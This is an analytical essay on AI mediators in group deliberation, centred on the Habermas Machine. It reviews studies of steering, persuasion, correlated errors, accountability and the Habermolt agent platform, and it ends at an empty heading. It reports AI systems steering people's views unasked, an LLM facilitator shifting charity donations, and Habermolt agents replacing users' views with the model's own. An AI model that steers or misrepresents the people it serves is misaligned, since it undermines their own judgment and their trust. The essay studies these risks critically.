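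Coaching can help people without replacing their words if it asks questions. In a small study for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students in China read about real civil cases and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The descriptions were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6 per cent of the key details and the others 68.1 per cent. The students without legal training lacked facts more than good wording, because they did not know which facts mattered. A coach could fill such a gap by asking the cleaner when the first bus ran, but would have to guess the time if it simply rewrote the comment.

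Studies of writing show a similar pattern. In the happiness experiment, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of people who wrote without it, and felt that the essays were just as much their own. But *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers in which suggestions that finished their sentences saved the Americans more effort and drew the Indians towards Western styles.

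Rewording thus helps a speaker when she can see it and refuse it. The Habermas Machine lets participants criticise the group statement, but it never shows a participant how it has interpreted her opinion. Before drafting anything, a mediator could summarise each opinion in one sentence and ask the participant to correct the summary. Since people can be satisfied with text that no longer sounds like them, the mediator should ask what is wrong or missing rather than whether they approve. The cleaner could then strike out "opposes development" before anyone else read it.

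## Do participants still form their own judgments?

The residents' views on the housing plan may be closer together after they discuss it. Whether that is welcome depends on what brought their views together and on which of two kinds of independence is at stake.

Moral independence means that nobody has to defer. A resident keeps it as long as her view rests on what she finds convincing, and the test of own judgment protects this kind of independence. Statistical independence means that people's errors are unrelated, so when one person is wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong. It matters for accuracy because combining people's judgments doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

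A group can have either kind of independence without the other. Five residents who read the same misleading report, think hard about it and reach the same false conclusion have each used their own judgment, but they share an error. If each resident instead obeys a different adviser, their errors may be unrelated, although none of them has judged anything. An AI mediator could damage both kinds of independence, since everyone in the group reads what it writes.

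### Reasons, deference and steering

Suppose three residents drop their objections to new flats after reading a group statement. Amina objected only because the site had no night bus, and she learns from the statement that one could serve it. Colin assumes that an algorithm has weighed everyone's views impartially and is probably right. Grace warms to the plan because the statement describes a new playground at length and mentions the lost parking only briefly.

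Amina has changed her mind for a reason. Colin has deferred, so he fails the own-judgment test unless he has accepted the mediator as an authority on housing. Estlund would object even then, because he thinks people should not surrender their moral judgment to a reliable procedure. Grace's case is the hardest because the wording has steered her, but she believes she is weighing reasons, and to some extent she is. Any short text has to emphasise some things over others, so emphasis alone can't count as steering. It is more useful to ask whether she would keep her new view if she learned what the text had left out and how the system had chosen it. Amina would keep hers, but Colin might not.

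Ratings taken before and after a discussion cannot distinguish these three people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) shows that the pattern of change across a group provides a little more information. Suppose five people rate a plan at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and later at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each keeping their place in the order. That looks like conformity or regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. If the later ratings are instead 3, 2, 5, 6 and 4, the spread has shrunk by the same amount but people have changed places, which suggests that arguments moved some of them and not others. Whether people change places is only a clue, because one good argument could move everybody towards the middle without changing their order.

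People defer to machines in some settings. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 32.7 per cent of the time, even though it gave no reasons. Judging faces is a low-stakes task, though, and people may hold more firmly to their views on asylum or housing.

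The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the same worry about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the AI ethics research group MINT, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* also calls the machine's apparent neutrality both a strength and a risk. Researchers could test how much it mattered that participants knew an algorithm had written the statements by showing two groups the same statement and telling one group that a person wrote it.

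### How opinions moved in the 2024 study

Tessler and colleagues measured division with an index of group agreement, the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60, so one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points. After mediation, the index rose by about eight points on average across the three main experiments, equivalent to one extra person switching to the larger side in every five groups.

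The reduction in division looks small partly because many groups had little division to begin with. In the first of the three experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two showed similar increases.

Learning what others thought does not seem to explain why groups converged, because the 372 participants who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change in group agreement. The estimate was a fall of half a point, with a standard error of one point, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed much of a rise. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation for the main result, because it would have affected these groups too.

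The comparison does not isolate the machine's contribution, because people who only read opinions also had no common text to vote on and no critique stage. Reading other people's views was not enough to bring a group together, but it is unclear whether the difference came from the machine's prose, the effort of criticising a draft or having one text in front of everybody.

At the end of each round, participants reported that their view had not changed in 60.3 per cent of cases, had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent and had moved in some other way in 4.6 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of cases, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants must have reported no change of view and still preferred the machine's text to their own.

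Participants may have preferred the machine's wording because it put their view better than they could in five minutes. The preference could also mean that they had adopted reasons and qualifications they would not have thought of, without noticing any change. A survey that asked people to explain their position again in their own words would help to separate these possibilities.

Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the initial positions of others in their group. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to move toward the group's view. The causation could run the other way, since people who have already adopted the group's view will naturally like a statement of it.

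### The assembly's shifts

The virtual citizens' assembly put the same nine questions to every group, so if separate groups shifted in the same direction, the cause must be something other than who happened to be in each group. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found some evidence of such a shared shift on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
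| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

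Support for easier asylum entry went from a minority to a majority, which in a real assembly could change the recommendation. An admirer of Habermas would expect free discussion to produce a shift like this. But the same model wrote every group's statements, and if those statements favoured one side of the asylum question, separate groups would also move together. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the British left, and researchers have found political biases in language models. The assembly had no comparison groups without the mediator, so the shifts alone cannot show whether discussion or bias in the model caused them.

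### Two tests for steering

Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and used it to test for steering in two ways. In the main experiments, they calculated the fraction of statements each group saw that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion, then tested whether people who saw more such statements moved further towards the majority. The estimated effect was 0.058 ($p = 0.37$). In the assembly, they tested whether the fraction of statements on the "agree" side predicted the proportion of the group who moved towards agreement. The estimated effect was 0.11 ($p = 0.152$).

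By the usual convention, a $p$-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect. They may be compatible with a sizeable effect too, and a confidence interval shows how large it could be. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.07, so the 95 per cent intervals are roughly

$$0.058 \pm 1.96 \times 0.07 = (-0.08,\ 0.20)$$

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.07 = (-0.03,\ 0.25)$$

The assembly's figure is easier to interpret. If the coefficient relates two fractions, a value of 0.25 would mean that about 12 or 13 more people in every 100 would move towards agreement if all the statements leaned that way instead of half. This is about the size of the shift on asylum. At the best estimate of 0.11, the same change would move five or six people in 100.

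The result therefore excludes a mediator that most people simply follow, but not one whose bias could turn a minority into a majority on a close question. If the true effect were 0.11, a test this imprecise would detect it only about one time in three. The paper's summary says that the shifts were not attributable to biases in the AI, a stronger claim than the data support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest developing such analyses further to track how mediators behave once people are using them. That would require far more groups.

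More data would not fix everything, because the tests measure only how far a text leans towards yes or no. The playground that won Grace over might not affect that measure. A tilt equally strong in every group would also be hard to find, since the method compares groups that saw more of it with groups that saw less. Tessler and colleagues infer from the first test that the contents of the statements moved people towards the majority, rather than mere exposure to the majority's side. That may be right, but a skilfully slanted text would also move people through its contents.

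The experiment with human mediators is somewhat reassuring. Opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement to the machine's. Tessler and colleagues conclude that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever writes the drafts. This is plausible, and it would mean that the machine has no special influence on people's views. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants in those rounds had read both statements. A cleaner experiment would give some groups only human drafts. It could also measure steering directly by giving other groups statements that the researchers had tilted by a known amount.

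### How persuasive are language models?

Experiments outside deliberation indicate roughly how much a language model can change people's views when someone uses it to persuade them. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. A conversation of about nine minutes with a leading model of the time shifted agreement by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

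A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against stronger human persuaders. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

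The Habermas Machine is less dangerous than these systems, partly because nobody instructs it to win an argument and it does not converse with participants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message of 200 words. Judging by their figures, the static message still moved people by about seven points, and a group statement is also a static message, of about 126 words. The amount of text matters too. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote 294 words per reply, while debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters they had coached fell to zero. The Habermas Machine shows people only a few paragraphs, so it has little opportunity to overwhelm them with facts.

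The Habermas Machine more closely resembles persuasive AI in how it is built. To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, had the language model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open-source models, but by well under one point for leading commercial ones. The Habermas Machine selects its statements in a similar way. It aims for endorsement rather than persuasion, but a text can gain endorsement either by fitting people's views or by changing them. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Giving models information about the individual added less than half a point on average, so the personalised part of the Habermas Machine's reward model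 is probably not the main risk.

Models also change people's views when not instructed to persuade. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models. About 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared the average shift on each of 65 proposals with the shift in earlier Deliberative Polls, where people had heard from experts and one another. The shifts tended to go in the same direction, while control conversations about travel showed no such match.

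The matching direction of opinion change is encouraging because it suggests that the models mostly presented considerations that also persuade people in a well-run assembly. But it does not show why people changed their minds, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. People who defer to a well-informed adviser will often reach the same views they would have reached through good discussion. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after conversations with a model, perhaps because model responses tend to match what people want to hear. The Habermas Machine did reduce division, so it must do something that private conversation with a chatbot does not.

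*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to real mediation. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a donation budget among three charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake across the two studies. In some rounds, a language model facilitated the chat. It did not significantly improve consensus, but it shifted the share going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though nobody had asked it to favour any charity. Participants also reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the result.

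The 5.5-point shift was the largest of several in an exploratory analysis, so a typical shift was smaller. A facilitator that joins a live chat also has more ways to influence people than one that drafts statements. Even so, the experiment shows that a facilitator can steer a group without changing how much its members agree, and that their level of trust will not reveal the steering.

### Writing with a machine

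Writing out an argument may influence a person's views more than reading it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments by Mor Naaman's team at Cornell University with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and some received AI suggestions for finishing their sentences, which the researchers had biased towards one side. Afterwards, the views of those who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the side the suggestions favoured on a five-point scale, even among those who accepted none. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not help.

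Interviews and logs from 1,291 writing sessions in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest that people writing with AI shift from searching their memory for ideas to judging and elaborating the ideas the AI presents. They still think, but about ideas they did not come up with.

People also readily accept text that a model writes for them, often including reasons they did not give. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the UK gave their views on political propositions, and a model wrote a paragraph on each person's behalf. Participants were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and usually only slightly. The rate stayed below 30 per cent whatever information the model had received, even when it had only a rating from 0 to 100 and supplied all the reasons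 itself.

The Habermas Machine avoids the worst of this because participants write their opinions alone before they see any machine text. Naaman takes the same precaution by writing down his own thoughts before using AI for help. An offer to polish or complete participants' opinions would be an obvious feature to add to an AI mediator, but it would remove this protection.

The protection weakens at the critique stage, where participants respond to a machine-written draft. They can say what is wrong with it, but the draft has already determined which considerations are under discussion. A similar effect occurs when people read a summary before making up their minds. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that reading an AI summary above search results moved attitudes and policy support towards the summary's stance. A council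 could reduce this effect by asking residents to reread their own opinion, and perhaps a few of their neighbours', before they criticise the draft.

### When everyone shares an influence

Participants keep their moral independence if none of them defers to the machine and each finds its drafts convincing on their merits. Even then, the group may lose accuracy if the drafts lead everyone into the same error.

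The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Take a question with a right answer and five voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

So the group is right 68 per cent of the time, more often than any of its members. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

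All this depends on the voters' errors being unrelated. When errors are correlated, adding people helps much less. Suppose each of $n$ people makes an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose information the group really has:

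$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 1,000 people and a correlation $r$ of only 0.05, the effective number of independent people is about 20. Recruiting a million people would not raise it above 20, because it cannot exceed $1/r$. The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for votes, but correlation makes votes less accurate too. If 1,000 people are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right when they are independent, but right only roughly 80 per cent of the time with that correlation.

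The correlation of 0.05 is illustrative and was not measured from any mediator. Ordinary deliberation also makes people's errors more alike, since they hear the same speakers and read the same briefing papers, but it can still make the group more accurate. Five people who agree completely have an effective number of one. If discussion has made their shared view 75 per cent likely to be right, they still do better than five independent voters whose majority is right 68 per cent of the time. A shared influence is harmful when the errors it spreads outweigh its improvement to individual judgment.

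A single influence can reach further in AI-mediated deliberation than in earlier forms. In the scheme of virtual tables that Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for a thousand residents, one system would write all 111 statements, from those of the hundred tables to the final text. A hundred human facilitators would have different blind spots, some of which would cancel out. If the model tends to overlook people who work at night, for example, it will tend to do so at every table, and the tables' statements will contain nothing to correct the omission at the next level.

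The same consideration changes how to read the assembly's shifts. If some 40 groups move towards easier asylum entry, their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right than it would be if each had worked alone, because one model drafted for all of them. Groups working alone would be close to 40 separate panels reaching the same verdict. The shared model weakens the evidence even if nobody was steered in any objectionable way.

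Using several models may help less than hoped. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six companies and found that they had very similar effects on people's views, with no reliable difference on any of 12 topics after adjusting for the number of comparisons. They also cite research showing that the political biases of different models are highly correlated. Models can share the same blind spots and still differ in how strongly they persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Grok 4 was less persuasive than models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when each had to argue for an assigned side.

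A council could protect itself more easily by keeping the opinions residents wrote before they saw a draft, because these still contain the residents' independent information. If the final statement at every table differs sharply from those opinions in the same direction, someone should find out which argument caused the shift and whether it is sound.

Correlated errors do not defeat Estlund's theory, because it rests on discussion rather than the jury theorem, and reasons are supposed to influence more than one person. But he requires the procedure to do better than random, and a mediator that misled every group about the same question could make it fail that standard on that question. Peter, who values continuing dissent, would be more troubled by the lost variety, because residents who have all absorbed the same framing are less likely to notice that they have misunderstood their problem.

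### Losing practice

Over time, people who let a machine find their common ground may get worse at finding it themselves. The political theorist Cristina Astier argues in *Enhancing Deliberation Through AI* that deliberation is supposed to transform the people who take part, and that AI may prevent them from developing skills that good deliberation depends on. She suggests that this could eventually affect whether people regard public decisions as legitimate.

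She identifies a real feature of the Habermas Machine. Participants practise stating a view and criticising a text, but they do not practise working out what would satisfy an opponent or finding wording that both sides can accept, because the machine does this for them within seconds. The human mediators in the 2024 study needed several minutes for this task, which requires a person to take everyone's position seriously at once. But most people at a public meeting never draft anything either. A resident who would otherwise have stayed at home loses no skill by spending 15 minutes with an AI mediator, and may gain some.

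There is little direct evidence on whether participants still form their own judgments. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that link reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, and notes that the results seem to depend on how people use it. The paper's experiment tested a use meant to strengthen reasoning. Before a discussion in groups of three, some of the 1,173 participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, or watched an unrelated video.

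The groups then talked without any AI present. Those who had used the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality, which measures how well participants justify claims, respect counterarguments and seek consensus. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. Written questions alone did not do as well, so the back-and-forth with the chatbot seems to have helped.

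The same language model served as both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions, so it may have favoured people who had picked up its way of putting things. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by checking its scores against a second model and against human ratings of 108 messages. The timing of opinion change is a more interesting complication. In the other two conditions, opinions moved after the group discussion, but people who had used the chatbot changed their opinions after talking to it, before they had met anybody. Li and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, and people often change their minds in private reflection. The researchers cite work on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more while members were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. Still, the change took place in a conversation that no other participant could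 see or challenge.

Designers can also build tools meant to teach. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that draws on interviews with real people and lets a user adjust a policy and see how the interviewees' predicted support changes, along with the reasons behind it. The user has to find a proposal that different people could accept, a task that the Habermas Machine takes over. Tessler, Evans and colleagues likewise imagine an AI that coaches participants before a group meets, though they warn that any assistant that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

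None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether skills fade or grow. To find out, researchers would have to follow groups over months, some with an AI mediator and some without, and then have all of them settle a new question unaided. Until such studies are done, a council that regularly uses a mediator could occasionally have residents draft their own compromise first and use the mediator only if they get stuck.

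## Can participants answer to one another through a mediator?

Leila objects to the new flats because the doctors' surgery on that side of town is full. Martin supports them and has heard that the surgery is about to hire two more doctors. At a public meeting, one of them would probably bring up the surgery, the other would reply, and somebody would offer to phone and check. With the Habermas Machine, each writes privately, Leila that the surgery is full and Martin that the town needs homes. The machine drafts a statement supporting the flats "provided local health services can cope". Both endorse it, but neither has answered the other or found out that they disagree about the surgery.

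The objection that AI mediation fails the test of mutual accountability runs as follows:

1. Deliberation has procedural epistemic value only where people respond to one another's claims.
2. In caucus mediation, participants respond only to a machine's text.
3. Caucus mediation therefore lacks procedural epistemic value.

Procedural epistemic value is Peter's term for the value deliberation has as a way of handling knowledge, beyond the accuracy of its results. The first premise rests on her own reading of the accountability thesis, on which each peer has a claim on the other. If a peer's disagreement were simply more evidence, like a calculator's answer that differs from yours, it would be enough for a mediator to report that two people out of five disagree with you. Unlike the claims between peers, a witness's authority runs one way, from the facts to her and from her to you. A group statement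 looks more like the witness's report, since participants can believe it or not but have nobody to answer.

Peter adds that this kind of value matters more when people have less access to an independent standard of truth. A phone call could settle the question about the surgery, but not whether the council should put families on its waiting list ahead of people who fear losing their view. On that question, the residents may have little to offer one another except an honest answer.

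The second premise is true of the 2024 protocol, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it. People often answer one another through intermediaries such as translators and journal editors, and nobody thinks this makes the exchange worthless. But a translator carries a claim to the person it concerns and brings back the reply, whereas the Habermas Machine merges five people's claims into one text. The argument works only if people cannot respond to one another by responding to that text.

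### Longino's norms applied to the machine

Longino's four norms for scientific communities, which Peter uses to spell out epistemic fairness, give a more detailed check.

| Norm | Does the Habermas Machine meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised venues for criticism | Partly | Everyone can criticise the first winning statement, but nobody can criticise another participant's opinion |
| Uptake of criticism | Partly | The text changes, but the people who hold the criticised view do not reply |
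| Public standards | Mostly not | Participants cannot see or dispute the standard by which drafts reach them |
| Tempered equality of authority | Mostly | Nobody can pull rank, but nobody can show that they know more either |

The clearest failure is the lack of public standards for arguing about which statement should win. Participants rate how well each statement is argued, whatever their own opinion, so they all answer at least one question about reasons. But the winner depends on how they rank the statements by agreement, and nobody has to explain a ranking. Two scientists who disagree about a result can argue over whether the sample was large enough because both accept that sample size matters, and a third can challenge that assumption. Leila has no comparable way to argue that a draft deserved to win. Palomo Hernández makes the related complaint that a democratic procedure should itself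 be open to challenge, and that the Habermas Machine's is not.

### What the critics say is missing

Palomo Hernández's main charge is that the Habermas Machine makes the participant a "political patient" rather than a political agent, because participants can neither defend their opinions to their peers nor test them against their peers' opinions. He draws on Matteo Pasquinelli's argument that automation copies the division of labour, splitting a complex job into small tasks that are cheap to do. By his count, participants act four times, twice to write something and twice to evaluate what the machine has written. Choosing between the first and revised winning statements is a fifth action. Participants do all of this alone, so he concludes that an exchange of arguments between peers cannot explain why they change their minds.

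"Patient" is too strong a word for participants whose opinions supply the content and whose votes can reject a draft. But he is right that they have no part in what happens between stating a view and judging the result, which is when people in an ordinary discussion answer one another.

Palomo Hernández also objects to the protocol's goal. The protocol always produces a winning statement, so a session cannot end with participants finding that two positions are irreconcilable. In his view, this makes agreement a necessary outcome and presents it as final, although democratic decisions should stay open to challenge. He is right that the protocol makes agreement necessary, but the design does not present it as final. Tessler and colleagues expect differences to persist and recommend using the machine inside a larger process. A council could still treat the text as final, but that would be the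 council's mistake. Palomo Hernández studied the published design rather than the system in use, and he says that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the nature of machine-generated agreement. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the argument as a conflict between optimising for consensus and "communicative autonomy", which people lack if they cannot contest how a system represents them. The kind of agreement matters for Leila and Martin because she takes "provided local health services can cope" to mean that the council should wait, and he takes it to mean that building can start. Ambiguous wording is easier for both to endorse, so a system that selects for endorsement will probably favour it.

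There is some evidence from *Habermolt*, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, that statements chosen for broad agreement tend to be vague. Its developers had two AI judges rate how easily a policymaker could act on a statement, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Statements that won the agents' ranked vote averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Statements that a model wrote in one step, with an instruction to be specific, averaged 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge found them much less representative of the users. The developers argue that a statement close to everyone's views has to stay near what they already share, which pushes it towards generic language.

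Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* (2024). He imagines people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine, and denies that this is deliberation at all. One of his reasons is that mutual respect and acknowledgement require people to engage with one another directly. He also points out that the 2024 study never measured participants' attitudes to each other. Two people could endorse the same statement without respecting each other. Researchers could easily measure these attitudes by asking participants before and after a session how reasonable they consider the people who disagree with them.

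### What the critiques changed

The designers' best reply is that participants' objections do have an effect. In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. That preference alone is weak evidence of this, because they saw the revision last, just after working on a critique, and people tend to value what they have worked for.

Tessler and colleagues excluded this explanation with their experiment on 245 people in 50 groups, in which only one version of the machine received the critiques. Everyone had written one, so effort could not explain a preference for one version's statements. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques more favourably, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for length. The estimated coefficient was 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12. If it is on the log-odds scale,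 like the study's comparisons with human mediators, the odds of a better ranking were about 1.4 times as high:

$$e^{0.34}\approx 1.4$$

This is good evidence that participants' critiques improved the text in their own judgment, which rebuts the objection that the critique stage has no real effect. It is weaker evidence of accountability, because the result is an average over groups, and one person's critique could be left out of the revision without changing that average much.

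A revision that participants prefer may also avoid an objection instead of answering it. Suppose the first draft includes the claim that local services can cope, Leila objects, and the mediator removes the claim. She will probably rank the revision higher. Martin, who has a reason to believe the claim, will not learn why it was removed, and Leila will not learn his reason. To test whether a revision answers objections, researchers would have to ask each critic whether and how it dealt with theirs. They could also withhold one person's critique at a time and see how the revision changes.

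### Can a machine take up an objection for someone else?

If Leila put her point to Martin, he would have to reconsider whether the surgery can cope, then change his mind or tell her why not. Uptake in Longino's and Peter's sense involves someone who may have to change their own view, and the drafting model has no view on the surgery to defend or give up.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes a tool, which supports human reasoning while people keep authority over what counts as a good reason, from an "epistemic agent", a participant whose contributions carry weight of their own. If the mediator is a tool, revising a draft is a kind of editing, and Martin still owes Leila an answer. Its revision might count as a response if it is an agent, but the response would be the machine's, not Martin's. Peter defines a peer loosely enough that some people might accept a capable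 model as one on a factual question. But an exchange between Leila and the model would still leave out the neighbour who disagrees with her and has to live under the same policy.

The final vote is a weak substitute for participants answering to one another. When Martin chooses a revised statement that includes Leila's condition, he accepts something she asked for, but he may not know that anyone asked for it, and he gives no reason. A legislature that voted on amendments without debating them would respond to its members' proposals in much the same way. This is better than ignoring the amendments, but few people would think it enough.

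The same objection would apply to a human mediator who collected five written opinions and returned with a draft. But a human mediator could also carry Leila's question to Martin and bring back his answer, and the Habermas Machine's protocol has no step for that.

The designers have two further replies. One is that a group statement can record a disagreement, so endorsing it need not mean hiding one. "We disagree about whether the surgery can cope" would be much more useful to Leila and Martin than the sentence they endorsed, because it would tell them what to find out. It is unclear how often the machine writes such sentences. On the study's scale from disagreement to agreement, 96 per cent of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions, but that would be true of statements that blur the two sides as well as those that set them out.

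The other reply is that privacy protects people. Tessler and colleagues note that in open discussion some people say what will make them look good, and some exaggerate their views to gain influence. If Leila's landlord is in the group, she may have a better reason to keep quiet. These problems are serious, and the theorists who prize direct engagement sometimes overlook them. But the problems justify hiding only who said something, not what was said, and a mediator could pass on an objection without the objector's name. Anonymous messages would still not restore the trust that can develop face to face.

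### Letting participants reply

The obvious remedy seems to be showing people one another's reasons. The 2024 study included something close to this, in which 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator and came no nearer to agreement. But a change in agreement is the wrong measure of accountability, because people can answer each other well and still disagree. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems. The participants also could only rate what they read. The arrangement roughly met Estlund's requirement that people's views be available to one another, but not Peter's requirement that people respond.

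To meet the objection, a protocol would need a step for replies. After the first opinions, the mediator could show each participant one claim that conflicts with their own, ask for a short answer, and send it back to the person who made the claim. Martin would read that the surgery is full and reply that it is hiring. In a group of five, this adds five short exchanges. It would also work for a thousand people, since each would still answer only one claim. This would give the mediator a new power to choose which claims get a reply, so participants should be able to ask for a different claim.

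Zaghouani proposes a more elaborate set of safeguards. The system would link each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it, and would check the link by removing a contribution, generating the clause again and seeing whether it changed. Each draft would carry a "tension" line naming conflicts of value that remain unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, with a larger allowance for people from under-represented groups. One suggested formula for that allowance is

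$$3+2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of representation that the person's group has. At 10 per cent this gives 4.8 challenges. The group would have to ratify the final text and could veto it. Zaghouani offers all this as a blueprint to test.

Most of these safeguards would make the system answerable to participants for what it writes about them. That matters and is close to what Volpe asks for, but the objection is about whether participants answer to one another. Leila could get a clause corrected without Martin having to answer to her at all. The tension line comes nearest to helping, because it gives them a question to take up with each other.

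A third option is to let people talk to one another with the model's assistance. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, participants answered one another in a live chat with an AI facilitator. They gave inclusivity as their main reason for preferring AI facilitators, but neither the survey nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Live discussion thus restores the chance to answer, but some people can still talk much more than others. Written replies through a mediator avoid some of that problem because everyone receives a claim and has a turn to respond.

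### When an AI representative deliberates for you

Participants in the Habermas Machine write their own opinions and read the result, but users of *Habermolt* need not do either. An AI agent interviews the user and keeps notes in a memory file. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, reads everyone else's, ranks the candidate statements, and may add one of its own if an important position is missing. Habermolt then uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the rankings.

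The platform has no rounds or fixed groups. When somebody adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next reviews it, so the result is always provisional. This meets one of Palomo Hernández's demands, that outcomes stay open to revision. But the platform has no critique stage. Users who dislike a statement edit their own agent's opinion or ranking, and nobody else receives an objection. The agents don't talk to one another either.

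The developers studied the platform after it had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They used text embeddings to score how similar the opinions in a deliberation were.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an outside system that the user ran | 0.747 | 107 |
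| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The developers suspect that the model's own view of a topic is replacing the agent's information about its user. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more definite views. Both problems weaken the comparison between opinions written with and without an interview, but they are less likely to explain the repeated opening.

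If two agents write nearly the same opinion for users who disagree, the disagreement never reaches the deliberation and nobody can be asked to answer it. Users could fix this by correcting their agent's notes, but an earlier count from the platform showed that few ever had. A correction also affects only future contributions, so the error remains in every deliberation the agent has already joined. The platform also cannot distinguish a user whose agent misread her from one who has changed her mind. The developers acknowledge that the changes of mind that justify deliberation now happen mostly among agents, if they happen at all, and that it is an open question whether these changes reach the people the agents represent.

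### How models deliberate among themselves

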